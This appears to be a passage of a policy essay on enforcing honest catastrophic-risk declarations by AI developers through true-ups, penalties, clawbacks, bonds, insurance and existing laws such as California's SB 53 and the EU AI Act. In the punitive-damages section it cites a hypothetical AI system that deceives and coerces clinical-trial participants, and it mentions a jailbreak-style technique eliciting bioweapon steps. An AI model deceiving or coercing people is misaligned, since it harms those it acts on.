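Small corrections are not worth a dispute, so the authority needs a tolerance band. If it copied the OECD's 20%, it would also need to choose the base for that percentage. Kluwer Tax Blog (2017) notes that the OECD bases one of its two exemptions on the price and the other on the forecasts, without explaining why. In the running example, the band would be $8 million if based on the charge paid and $40 million if based on the correct charge.

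A band set at a fixed sum, such as $20 million, would be simpler. The authority should compare that sum with the total difference over several years, as the American rule does with profits. Otherwise a developer could understate its charge by $19 million a year for six years and keep $114 million. Once the total exceeds the band, the developer should owe the whole difference. The band should not protect deliberate understatements, however small.

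Developers that declared too much should get refunds on the same terms. As a precedent, American rules on long-term contracts already have companies recompute past tax using actual prices and costs. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a company's recomputed tax for 1986 is $966 instead of $1,104, and the company receives interest on the $138 difference.

Refunds would tempt developers to run many new tests on an old model and submit only the one that made it look safest. A refund claim should therefore include every test of the model since filing, and should open that year's whole declaration to audit.

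A look-back period of six years, counting the year of filing, seems reasonable for true-ups. It is about as long as the OECD's five years of sales and longer than the three years for premium audits. A much longer period would bring diminishing returns, because models soon go out of use and employees forget why they made particular judgements. Fraud should have no time limit, as in US tax law. The IRS normally has three years to reopen a return, or six if the taxpayer left out more than a quarter of its gross income, but it can reopen a fraudulent return at any time.

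A developer that wanted more certainty could agree on its method with the authority before filing. The authority could then not use later evidence to reopen the method, as with the OECD's exemption for advance agreements. It could still correct the facts to which the developer had applied the method.

### One declaration, reopened two years later

Suppose the developer in the running example declares 0.2% for a model that it replaces after a year. Two years after the developer files, a university laboratory publishes a prompting technique that gets the old model to complete most steps of a bioweapons exercise. The authority presumes that the declaration was too low and reopens it.

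The developer replies that the technique didn't exist when it filed. Auditors then run the prescribed tests on the archived model with the tools of that time. If the model fails the exercise and the developer can show that it made a fair allowance for better techniques, the rebuttal succeeds. The past charge stands, and the discovery affects only future declarations.

If the model completes the exercise with the old tools, the rebuttal fails. The auditors conclude that a careful assessor would have put the chance of this ability at 25% and the total risk at 1%. The unpaid charge is $160 million. With two years' interest at 10%, the developer owes $194 million.

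The authority then looks at why the figure was wrong. If a data fault hid the result despite reasonable controls, the developer owes only the true-up. If one of its teams had seen the result and a manager removed it from the file, the developer also owes a penalty, which is a further $320 million at a penalty multiple of 3.

| What the auditors find | True-up with interest | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
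| Only the new technique reveals the danger, and the developer had allowed for such techniques | None | None | None |
| The old tools reveal it, and the developer made an honest error | $194 million | None | $194 million |
| The developer saw the result and hid it | $194 million | $320 million | $514 million |

The authority can collect the $194 million while fault is still in dispute. This would be a large improvement on the Medicare audits, where disputes about method have delayed repayment for more than fifteen years.

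### Developers that correct themselves

A developer may discover its own error before the authority does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of encouraging offenders to report themselves. The authority doesn't have to spend money detecting them, and offenders who report face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

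The discount need not weaken deterrence. If a developer can settle for a fixed sum just below the expected cost of staying silent, it gains by reporting itself, but planning from the start to lie and then confess would have gained it almost nothing. In the running example, suppose the authority catches and proves a third of understatements and the multiple is 5. The developer would pay $800 million if caught, so the expected cost of staying silent is $267 million. The authority could let it settle for about $260 million, which is the $160 million true-up plus a reduced penalty of about $100 million.

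If developers could wait until auditors were about to find the understatement and still get the discount, they would have little reason to confess earlier. By waiting, the developer in the example would pay about $267 million a third of the time, or $89 million on average, to avoid $160 million. If every developer is audited each year, the discount should therefore end before the authority announces which records it will open.

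A developer that discovers an honest error should have a short period, perhaps 30 days, to file a correction and pay only the true-up. If it knowingly leaves the error in place after that, the authority should treat the understatement as deliberate.

Guerrero (2011), in *Essays in Regulatory Economics*, studied American state laws that reward companies for auditing their own environmental compliance. Some states made the information in these audits legally privileged, which tended to reduce pollution and the need for government enforcement. Sweeping immunity from penalties increased both, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. The evidence comes from factories, where regulators can measure emissions, but it supports reducing penalties rather than waiving them entirely.

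Privilege is harder to copy, because the authority needs to read a developer's own tests to check its declaration. A compromise would keep voluntary self-audits out of private lawsuits but give the authority full access to them.

Developers also need to know in advance what they will owe if they admit to misreporting. In December 2025 the IRS proposed a clearer and more predictable system for voluntary disclosure, with simpler penalties, according to McDermott's *IRS roundup* (2026). A published formula would make disclosure similarly clear and predictable under a risk charge.

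### Recovering executives' bonuses

Shareholders bear a penalty on the company, but the managers who signed the declaration may keep the bonuses they earned from it. Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 0.5% of profits. The understatement adds $160 million to profits, so it adds $800,000 to the bonus.

The United States has two main rules for recovering pay when a listed company corrects its accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies only to chief executives and chief financial officers, and only when misconduct caused the correction. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a broader rule that applies even without misconduct. If a company has to restate its accounts because of a material error, it must recover the excess incentive pay that current and former executive officers received over the previous three financial years. The rule covers pay tied to financial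 results or the share price. The company cannot reimburse the executives for what they repay. It can forgo recovery if the outside costs would exceed the amount recovered.

Neither rule would cover most understatements of AI risk. Private companies are generally exempt, and $160 million may be too little to make a very large technology company restate its accounts. Companies also restate accounts only to correct an error, such as ignoring facts that existed at the time, and not when new information changes an estimate, so many true-ups would not trigger a clawback. A risk charge would need its own trigger, such as a final ruling that a developer had paid at least $20 million too little.

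Taking back only the excess would deter executives no better than a true-up deters companies. With a 20% chance of detection, the chief executive would expect to keep $640,000 of the $800,000. Banks put more at stake by deferring bonuses, which they can cancel before the employee receives them. EU law requires banks to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, generally for at least four years, and 60% of very large bonuses. British banks must also be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. In October 2025, however, British regulators cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years, about half its previous length.

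Suppose the chief executive has $6 million in deferred pay and would lose all of it for a deliberate understatement. A 20% chance of detection makes the expected loss $1.2 million, which is more than the $800,000 gain. The deferral period should match the look-back period, or the company will have paid the money out before the last audit.

Evidence on whether clawbacks work is mixed. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that American companies restated their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawback policies. In a 2015 study, they found that managers at such companies relied less on accounting choices to raise reported profits but more on real cuts, such as to research spending. An AI developer's managers might similarly cancel tests instead of editing the results. Companies that chose to adopt the policies may also have differed from others in other ways.

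Fewer restatements can also mean that managers admit fewer errors. In an experiment by Jonathan Pyzoha, also from 2015, financial executives with more incentive pay were less willing to accept a restatement when a clawback was in force, especially if the auditor seemed weak. The authority, not the developer, should therefore decide when a clawback applies.

There is less evidence on deferral. In a theoretical model by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, moderate deferral can make bankers more careful, but very strict requirements backfire. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so they would probably have to offer higher pay to make up for long delays. Limiting deferral to the executives who approve declarations would keep that cost down.

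### What can put the money out of reach

Cancelling an unpaid bonus is much easier than recovering one that someone has spent. After Wells Fargo's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, including $41 million in stock he had not yet fully earned. Pay contracts should let the developer cancel or reclaim bonuses after an executive leaves, so that executives can't easily keep them by resigning.

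Dividends are harder to recover. A listed company may have paid them to thousands of shareholders, many of whom have since sold their shares, and company law usually lets creditors reclaim dividends only in narrow circumstances, such as insolvency. The authority will normally have to recover this money from the developer itself, which is one reason to hold some of it in advance.

Permits raise a different problem, because the developer may have sold them to someone who knew nothing about the understatement. Suppose the authority gave the developer 100 free permits. By declaring 0.2%, the developer needed only 40 and sold the other 60 for $60 million. Cancelling those 60 would punish the buyers. The authority should instead make the developer buy and surrender the 160 permits it should have used, which would also restore the cap. If the price had risen from $1 million to $1.5 million, this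 would cost the developer $240 million. If the price had fallen to $500,000, it would cost only $80 million, so the developer should also pay the difference from the original price in cash.

Acquisitions can separate a model from the company that owes money for it. A buyer of a whole company generally takes on its debts, but a buyer of its assets often doesn't. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company. A similar deal could leave an authority pursuing a firm with few employees and little future income. The law could make anyone who acquires a model, or the main rights to it, liable for its unpaid charges.

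Courts may also limit recovery under laws passed after the conduct they cover. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress retroactively withdraw a tax deduction about a year after creating it, even from an executor who had relied on it. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court stopped the government from billing a company for retired miners' health care decades after it had left coal mining. New criminal penalties cannot apply to past conduct.

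A court can also treat a recovery as a penalty, whatever the law calls it. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC's recovery of illegal profits was a penalty, so a five-year time limit applied. A legislature should therefore set out the recovery rules and their time limits before developers file their first declarations. Some executives will have contracts that predate the law, so the authority could refuse any declaration unless the executive who signs it has agreed in writing to the clawback terms.

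## Secure payment before a catastrophe occurs

True-ups and penalties work only if the developer still has money when the authority collects them. After a catastrophe it may have none, and the developer can foresee this when it files.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how liability weakens when people lack the assets to pay damages. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 in damages the same as one that would bring $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities that aren't worth their full cost.

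Suppose a developer has $3 billion in assets and faces no risk charge, only the threat of a lawsuit. A safeguard that costs $15 million and cuts the yearly risk of a $20 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% prevents $20 million of expected harm. But it saves the developer only $3 million in expected damages, so the developer won't buy it. This problem is widespread if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

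### Why the extra penalty is worth nothing

Damages at least put the developer's $3 billion at stake, but adding a penalty for misreporting may put nothing more at stake. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and its model does $200 billion of damage. Damages alone would take the whole $50 billion, leaving nothing to pay the penalty, so the developer would lose the same amount whether it had declared its risk honestly or lied.

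Let A be the developer's assets, D the damages and F the penalty for the false declaration. After a catastrophe, having lied costs the developer an extra:

min(A, D + F) − min(A, D)

This is zero whenever the damages equal or exceed the assets. The table uses a penalty of $32 billion, the amount that the formula for honest reporting without audits would add for declaring 0.2% instead of 1%.

| Damage done | Honest developer pays | Dishonest developer pays | Cost of having lied |
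|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $42 billion | $32 billion |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| $200 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |

The penalty therefore deters least where the possible harm is greatest. Ranking the penalty ahead of victims' claims would not strengthen deterrence, because the developer would still lose $50 billion and the victims would receive less. A developer with $500 billion could pay both the penalty and the claims, unless it had put its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets.

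### When nobody is left to collect

Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that some harms would leave no working court in which to sue. Government funds are no solution in the very worst cases, because governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, as Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. A smaller catastrophe could still destroy the evidence. If a cyberattack wiped the developer's test logs, a court could have no way to establish what the developer knew when it filed, even if the court still functioned and the developer was solvent.

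A developer may also expect its own success to protect it from a penalty. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that within five years its models will give it enough political influence to block any case against it. A penalty due after that has only 60% of its face value as a deterrent, so an $800 million penalty would have to be raised to $1.33 billion, before interest, to deter the developer equally.

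Expected wealth alone doesn't have this effect, since a rich company can still pay $800 million, but the prospect of wealth can make lying more profitable. If an honest declaration would delay a release and cut the developer's chance of winning a $100 billion market by one percentage point, it would cost the developer an expected $1 billion on top of the $160 million in charges. At a 20% detection probability, the payment would then have to be $5.8 billion.

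The authority should therefore penalize a false declaration whether or not a catastrophe follows. It needs to act on evidence that exists before a catastrophe, such as a hidden test result, and collect from funds it can already access. The penalty needed for deterrence is also much smaller this way. If only a catastrophe could trigger payment, the yearly chance of paying would be about 1%, and deterrence would require a $16 billion penalty. If audits detect and prove 20% of understatements, the required penalty falls to $800 million, which many developers could set aside.

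### A bond for the running example

US nuclear operators already have to guarantee payments they may owe years later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, they can place government securities in escrow, where an independent holder keeps them until a set condition is met. They can also use a bank's letter of credit or a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay if the operator doesn't. A surety that pays will normally try to recover the money from the operator.

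An AI authority can't match the bond to the actual understatement, which it doesn't know. It shouldn't set the bond as a multiple of the declared charge either, because the biggest liars would post the least. It could instead choose a reference risk, the highest it considers plausible for a model with those capabilities, and require:

bond = penalty multiple × (reference risk − declared risk) × assessed harm

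With a reference risk of 1% and a multiple of 5, the developer that declares 0.2% must post a bond of 5 × 0.8% × $20 billion, or $800 million. If its investors expect 10% a year and the securities in escrow yield 4%, the bond costs it 6% a year, or $48 million.

| Declared risk | Yearly charge | Bond | Yearly cost of the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 million | None | None |
| 0.5% | $100 million | $500 million | $30 million |
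| 0.2% | $40 million | $800 million | $48 million |
| 0% | None | $1 billion | $60 million |

The bond burdens developers whose models really are safer. A developer whose evidence supports a risk estimate of 0.2% would pay more for its bond than for its charge. A surety fee of 2% would reduce the bond's cost to $16 million, but the surety would probably want collateral from a financially weak developer.

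The cost also accumulates over the look-back period. Six open declarations with $800 million behind each would tie up $4.8 billion, at a cost of $288 million a year. The authority could instead hold the full bond only until it finished that year's audit, then keep the $160 million needed for a true-up. The smaller amount is enough because a 20% chance of detection in the first year and a multiple of 5 already meet the deterrence condition. This would reduce the amount tied up to $1.6 billion and the cost to $96 million a year.

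The reference risk must not be too low. A developer that declared 0.2% when the evidence supported 5% would avoid $960 million in charges. If the authority could collect only the $800 million bond, the developer would gain $160 million even if it were certain to be caught.

Some developers could not post a bond. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out some people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is lower than the full harm. A bond sized to the penalty is well within that limit, at 4% of the assessed harm, but a start-up with $300 million still couldn't afford it. The start-up could avoid the bond by declaring 1%, but the $200 million charge would take most of its money.

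### Executives and owners

Deferred bonuses deter misreporting much less if the company itself holds them. A catastrophe that bankrupts the company could wipe out a chief executive's $6 million in deferred pay whether or not the declaration was honest, so the threat of cancelling it adds no deterrence in that case. If an outside trust held the money in government securities, the company's creditors couldn't take it. The trustee would cancel the payment only if the authority proved a deliberate understatement. The $6 million can influence one person's decision to sign, but it can't replace an $800 million penalty on the company.

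Making executives personally liable for the whole penalty would achieve little, because someone with $20 million can't pay $800 million either. Companies also insure their directors and officers against such claims, so the law would have to forbid insurers and employers from paying. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison can influence people whose assets are too small for fines to deter them, though imprisonment is costly to carry out. Prosecutors would also have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, which would limit prison to the clearest cases, such as when a manager deleted a test result.

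The law can also extend liability to a developer's owners. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the owners have assets of their own and can control the company. A parent company that runs its AI business through a subsidiary meets both conditions, so it should guarantee the subsidiary's penalties. A small investor with no access to test results can't prevent a false declaration, and would ask for a higher return if held liable.

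### Compulsory insurance

Developers with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes towards damages they would never have paid. A legal requirement to buy cover can correct this. In Shavell's 2005 article, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so their expected liability is $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability if they were uninsured.

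This works only if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. If it can't, insurance can make them less careful. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If better staff training would not lower its premium, it may decide not to pay for the training.

An AI insurer that relied on declared risk would have the same problem as the authority. For $10 billion of cover, the developer in the running example would pay about $20 million a year, while the expected payout is $100 million a year. The insurer would lose an average of $80 million a year, so it has a strong reason to do its own checks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to take on part of a regulator's role in this way, but not to replace regulation.

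The insurer should have to pay victims even if the developer lied to it, and then recover what it can from the developer. No policy should cover the penalty for misreporting, or the penalty would hardly deter the developer.

Finding enough insurance may be harder than writing the rules. Weil said in 2024 that the largest policies tended to be capped at about $10 billion, half of the assessed harm in the running example. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from existing policies. They think insurers could provide billions in cover for businesses that use AI agents by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates. They expect insurers to provide only part of the money for the worst risks from leading developers.

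Investors could provide some of the rest through catastrophe bonds. They put money into a trust and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified catastrophe happens. The money is therefore available before any catastrophe. However, the bond pays out after a catastrophe whether or not the developer's declaration was false, and the investors bear the loss instead of the developer. A bond's price could also provide an outside estimate of the risk to compare with the developer's declaration. Trout and colleagues caution that investors know far less than the developers, so someone would still have to assess the risk first.

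### The nuclear industry's mutual pool

American nuclear operators insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes a share of the excess, called a retrospective premium, of up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this second layer is worth about $15 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A surcharge can add 5% to the premiums, and after that Congress decides whether to provide more.

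An operator has to pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor for one accident, so the full premium would take seven years to collect. Operators must show every year that they could pay, either with one of the guarantees described above or with certified accounts. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay in its place, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence.

The ownership of the plants could still make collection difficult. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that limited liability companies, whose debts normally don't fall on their parent companies, owned 31 of the 103 operating plants. The NRC (2004) replied that all its licensees probably had enough assets to pay. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not test whether they could, because it cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of the first layer at the time.

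A pool of twelve AI developers would be much weaker, since at $158 million each they would contribute only $1.9 billion. To cover a $20 billion catastrophe after the first $500 million, each would have to pay about $1.6 billion, perhaps while frightened customers and investors were leaving the whole industry.

A pool may be more useful for enforcing honest declarations. If the other eleven developers had to cover an $800 million penalty that one couldn't pay, each would owe about $73 million, so they would want to know whether that developer's declaration was sound. Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer partly because members press one another to be careful. The inspectors would have to work for the pool and keep each member's secrets from its rivals. But if most members were understating their own risk, few would want strict inspections.

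The nuclear scheme also does little to reward safety. Trout notes that operators' fees for government cover depended on the plant's maximum power, so an operator could lower them only by building a smaller plant. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects more broadly that the act limits operators' liability and leaves the public to bear the remaining losses. He thinks that may be acceptable for nuclear power, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for AI, where nobody knows which rules would be enough.

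### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risk when one of their models causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

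Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own harm, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of EP across all compensable harms. If EP equals EA and CT is $10 million, each participant receives 1% of $2 billion.

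The proposal would trigger payment before a catastrophe, but the accidents that reveal the risk may never happen. Suppose the chance of one is only 10%. A developer that would owe $2 billion if it happened expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risks. The formula corrects for this, because CT falls to $1 million and the total award rises to $20 billion. But that award could bankrupt the developer, which would again be unable to pay in full. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if such accidents are unlikely, and that companies might eliminate the small harms without reducing the large risk. But he points out that the damages need not be paid often, or at all, if developers expect to owe them.

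Courts may also be an obstacle, because they normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He thinks courts are unlikely to make the change themselves and would prefer legislation. Trout doubts that courts could estimate the catastrophic risk consistently, and thinks developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

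Developers could also hide the cases. A developer that feared a $2 billion award could offer each of the 100 participants $1 million, ten times their losses, to settle in secret, which would total $100 million. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to report every such incident and settlement to the authority.

Where a risk charge exists, a near miss is most useful as a reason to audit past declarations. If the audit finds an understatement, the authority can collect from the bond without persuading a jury to price a catastrophe that didn't happen. If a court does award punitive damages, it should subtract the charge already paid for the same risk so that an honest developer doesn't pay twice.

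Trout instead proposes a compulsory fee, paid before each training run and based on a survey of experts. The survey would use a payment rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This encourages respondents to be honest if they expect most others to be. Developers would take part in the survey and would gain from a lower fee, so Trout suggests calculating each company's fee without its own estimate. The developer in the running example would then save nothing by declaring 0.2%. But the outside experts would not know about any test result it had hidden, so their estimates might also be too low.

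### Suspension and prior approval

A permit gives the authority something to take from a developer that has no money. If a model earns $500 million a month, a two-month suspension costs the developer $1 billion in sales, even if its assets are small. The authority could also keep the suspension in place until the developer filed a corrected declaration, so delay would hurt the developer and not the authority. But a suspension would also hurt customers. If hospitals or banks depended on the model, developers might not believe that the authority would switch it off. The authority could instead suspend permission to train or release new models.

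Prior approval goes further by keeping a model off the market until the authority is satisfied. It is the strongest option against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to impose a penalty, because it doesn't depend on the developer's assets. The authority can also refuse approval when the evidence is merely inadequate, whereas it must prove that the declaration was false to impose a penalty.

Weil replies that a regulator deciding whether to approve a model must make much the same estimate of risk as a court, but earlier and with less information. He would rather let a developer release a model if an insurer will cover it, and require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. His argument is weaker for harms that no insurer could cover.

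Approval also relies on the developer's declaration, and it makes lying more profitable. If an honest declaration of 1% would delay a release by six months, a false one gains the developer $3 billion in sales and saves it the $160 million in charges.

However, if the audit happens before release, a developer caught lying never makes those sales. If the audit catches 80% of understatements, the developer has a 20% chance of gaining $3.16 billion, worth $632 million on average. A penalty of $790 million would cancel that out, and the $800 million bond would cover it. If the audit catches only a third of understatements, the penalty would have to be $6.3 billion.

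Approval therefore can't replace audits and penalties, but it can make them effective where a later penalty would fail. If a model could do more harm than any court could make its developer pay for, the authority should withhold approval until it has finished the audit and the developer has posted the bond.

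## Test existing AI laws against the deterrence condition

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws that make large AI developers describe the catastrophic risks of their models. None of these laws charges developers for the risk, so understating it does not save a developer $160 million. A developer can still gain if understating the risk lets it avoid safeguards or a delayed release. A legislature might also add a risk charge to one of these laws and keep the existing penalties, so it matters how large a gain those penalties could deter.

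### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

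The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. Developers do not have to state the probability of such an incident, so if one writes "very low", the state has no figure to compare with a supported estimate of 1%.

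SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are both reasonable and made in good faith. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty applies only to large developers. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no fine for them.

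Legislators had considered a stricter law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also added the good-faith exception and let developers keep their assessments of internal models confidential. These changes weaken deterrence by reducing the fine, the chance that someone finds a false statement, and the chance that the state can prove it.

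New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely. Both allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and both take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois will also require each large developer to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, which is a narrower task than estimating what probability the evidence supports.

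*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they report. So far California relies more on trust than on verification, because the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but nobody has to audit the risk assessments. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish but requires them to keep the redacted information for five years, which would help an auditor. It has no similar rule for test logs.

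### What a $1 million cap can deter

Where there is no charge to pay back, understating is unprofitable if the detection probability times the fine at least equals the gain. A $1 million fine cannot deter an understatement that gains more than $1 million, even if detection is certain. If California imposed this fine for the understatement in the running example, the penalty multiple would be 1/160, or about 0.006, while deterrence requires at least 1.

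Large developers would hardly notice such a fine. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $17 billion in quarterly revenue reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

The table compares single fines at their legal maximum. The European figure is for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

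| Fine | Maximum | Largest gain it deters at 20% detection | Detection probability needed to deter a $160 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 | Impossible |
| RAISE or SB 315, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | Impossible |
| SB 53 before amendment | $10 million | $2 million | Impossible |
| EU AI Act | $2.04 billion | $408 million | 8% |

Even when a developer commits many violations, the fines may not match the $160 million gain. SB 53's penalty clause does not say how to count violations. Suppose a developer repeats a false claim in its yearly framework, six model reports and four quarterly summaries, and a court treats each document as a separate violation. California could then fine it up to $11 million. If New York and Illinois counted the same 11 documents, each could fine it up to $31 million. Even if every violation were detected and fined at the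 maximum, the total of $73 million would be less than half the gain.

The result would change if courts counted each day that a false statement stayed online as a separate violation. A year of violations would bring a maximum fine of $365 million in California alone, enough to deter a $160 million gain at a detection probability of 44%. But it is hard for developers to predict how a judge will count violations, and a legislature could write the counting method into the law.

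### Fines based on turnover

The EU AI Act avoids much of this problem by linking the maximum fine to the size of the company. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentional or negligent violations, up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until August 2, 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge yet.

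Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask for documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. The maximum fine also applies to a provider that refuses access to its model or gives misleading information when asked.

For the company with $68 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, which would deter the $160 million understatement if the chance of detection and proof were about 8%. If the understatement also avoided the two-week release delay, the total gain would be $410 million and the required chance would rise to 20%. A competent yearly audit might achieve either rate.

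But the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so it may impose much less than the maximum. If developers expected a fine of $204 million, a tenth of the maximum, the detection probability would have to be 78% to deter the $160 million understatement.

Turnover is also a poor basis for setting the maximum fine when a company grows very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A company with four such quarters would have a turnover of $5.6 billion and face a maximum fine of $168 million the following year. That fine would deter a $160 million gain only if the probability of detection were at least 95%. If the Commission uses the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, a slow investigation could raise the maximum for a growing company. For a failing company, the maximum would fall along with its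 ability to pay.

The maximum also has the weakness of a flat fine, because it stays the same however much risk a developer hides. At a 20% detection probability, a developer that could save $960 million by declaring a risk of 0.2% instead of 5% would still expect to gain. A risk charge could use a share of turnover as a minimum penalty for serious cases, alongside the penalty multiple.

### Whether reputation and investors make up the difference

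The fine may be only a small part of what a developer loses when its dishonesty comes to light. If L is the value of the customers, investors and goodwill it would lose, the condition becomes:

detection probability × (fine + L) ≥ gain

With SB 53's $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, deterring a company from misreporting to gain $160 million requires that being caught cost it at least another $799 million (L) beyond the fine. That is only 1.2% of annual sales for the company with $68 billion in sales, so these other losses could plausibly be large enough to deter it.

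Research on other industries suggests that a company's reputational loss depends on whom it harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that when American companies were caught misstating their accounts, reputational damage cost shareholders about 7.5 times as much as the legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff and two other colleagues found that companies' market value fell by roughly the amount of their legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. Investors stop trusting a company that has cheated them, but pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter.

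A false statement about catastrophic risk is more like pollution, because most of the people it endangers are not the developer's customers. Some customers would still care, and a hospital might avoid a supplier that had deceived its regulator, particularly if the supplier had hidden a test result about a model the hospital was using.

Securities law could make misreporting more expensive if a developer repeated its false claim to investors. Investors could sue under section 11, the provision at issue in *Omnicare*, or under the general ban on securities fraud, which also covers sales of private shares but requires proof of intent or recklessness. However, they can normally recover only their own losses. Understating catastrophic risk may raise profits while outsiders bear most of the danger, so the share price may not fall much when the false claim is discovered unless the developer also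 faces a large fine or loses customers. Securities lawsuits are therefore likely to magnify other penalties more than they replace them.

Developers may also behave well to avoid provoking stricter laws. This threat deters each developer less because the whole industry would share the cost. If one developer's dishonesty led to rules that cost each of twelve developers $100 million, the industry would lose $1.2 billion, but the dishonest developer would lose only $100 million and keep its $160 million gain.

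Some companies say they want stricter rules anyway. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that SB 53 should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). The next month, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised on OpenAI's behalf to push for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that asks for such rules may not fear them much, especially if its rivals would have to follow them too.

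### Allegations under SB 53

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, though the law is less than a year old. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards required by its own framework. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

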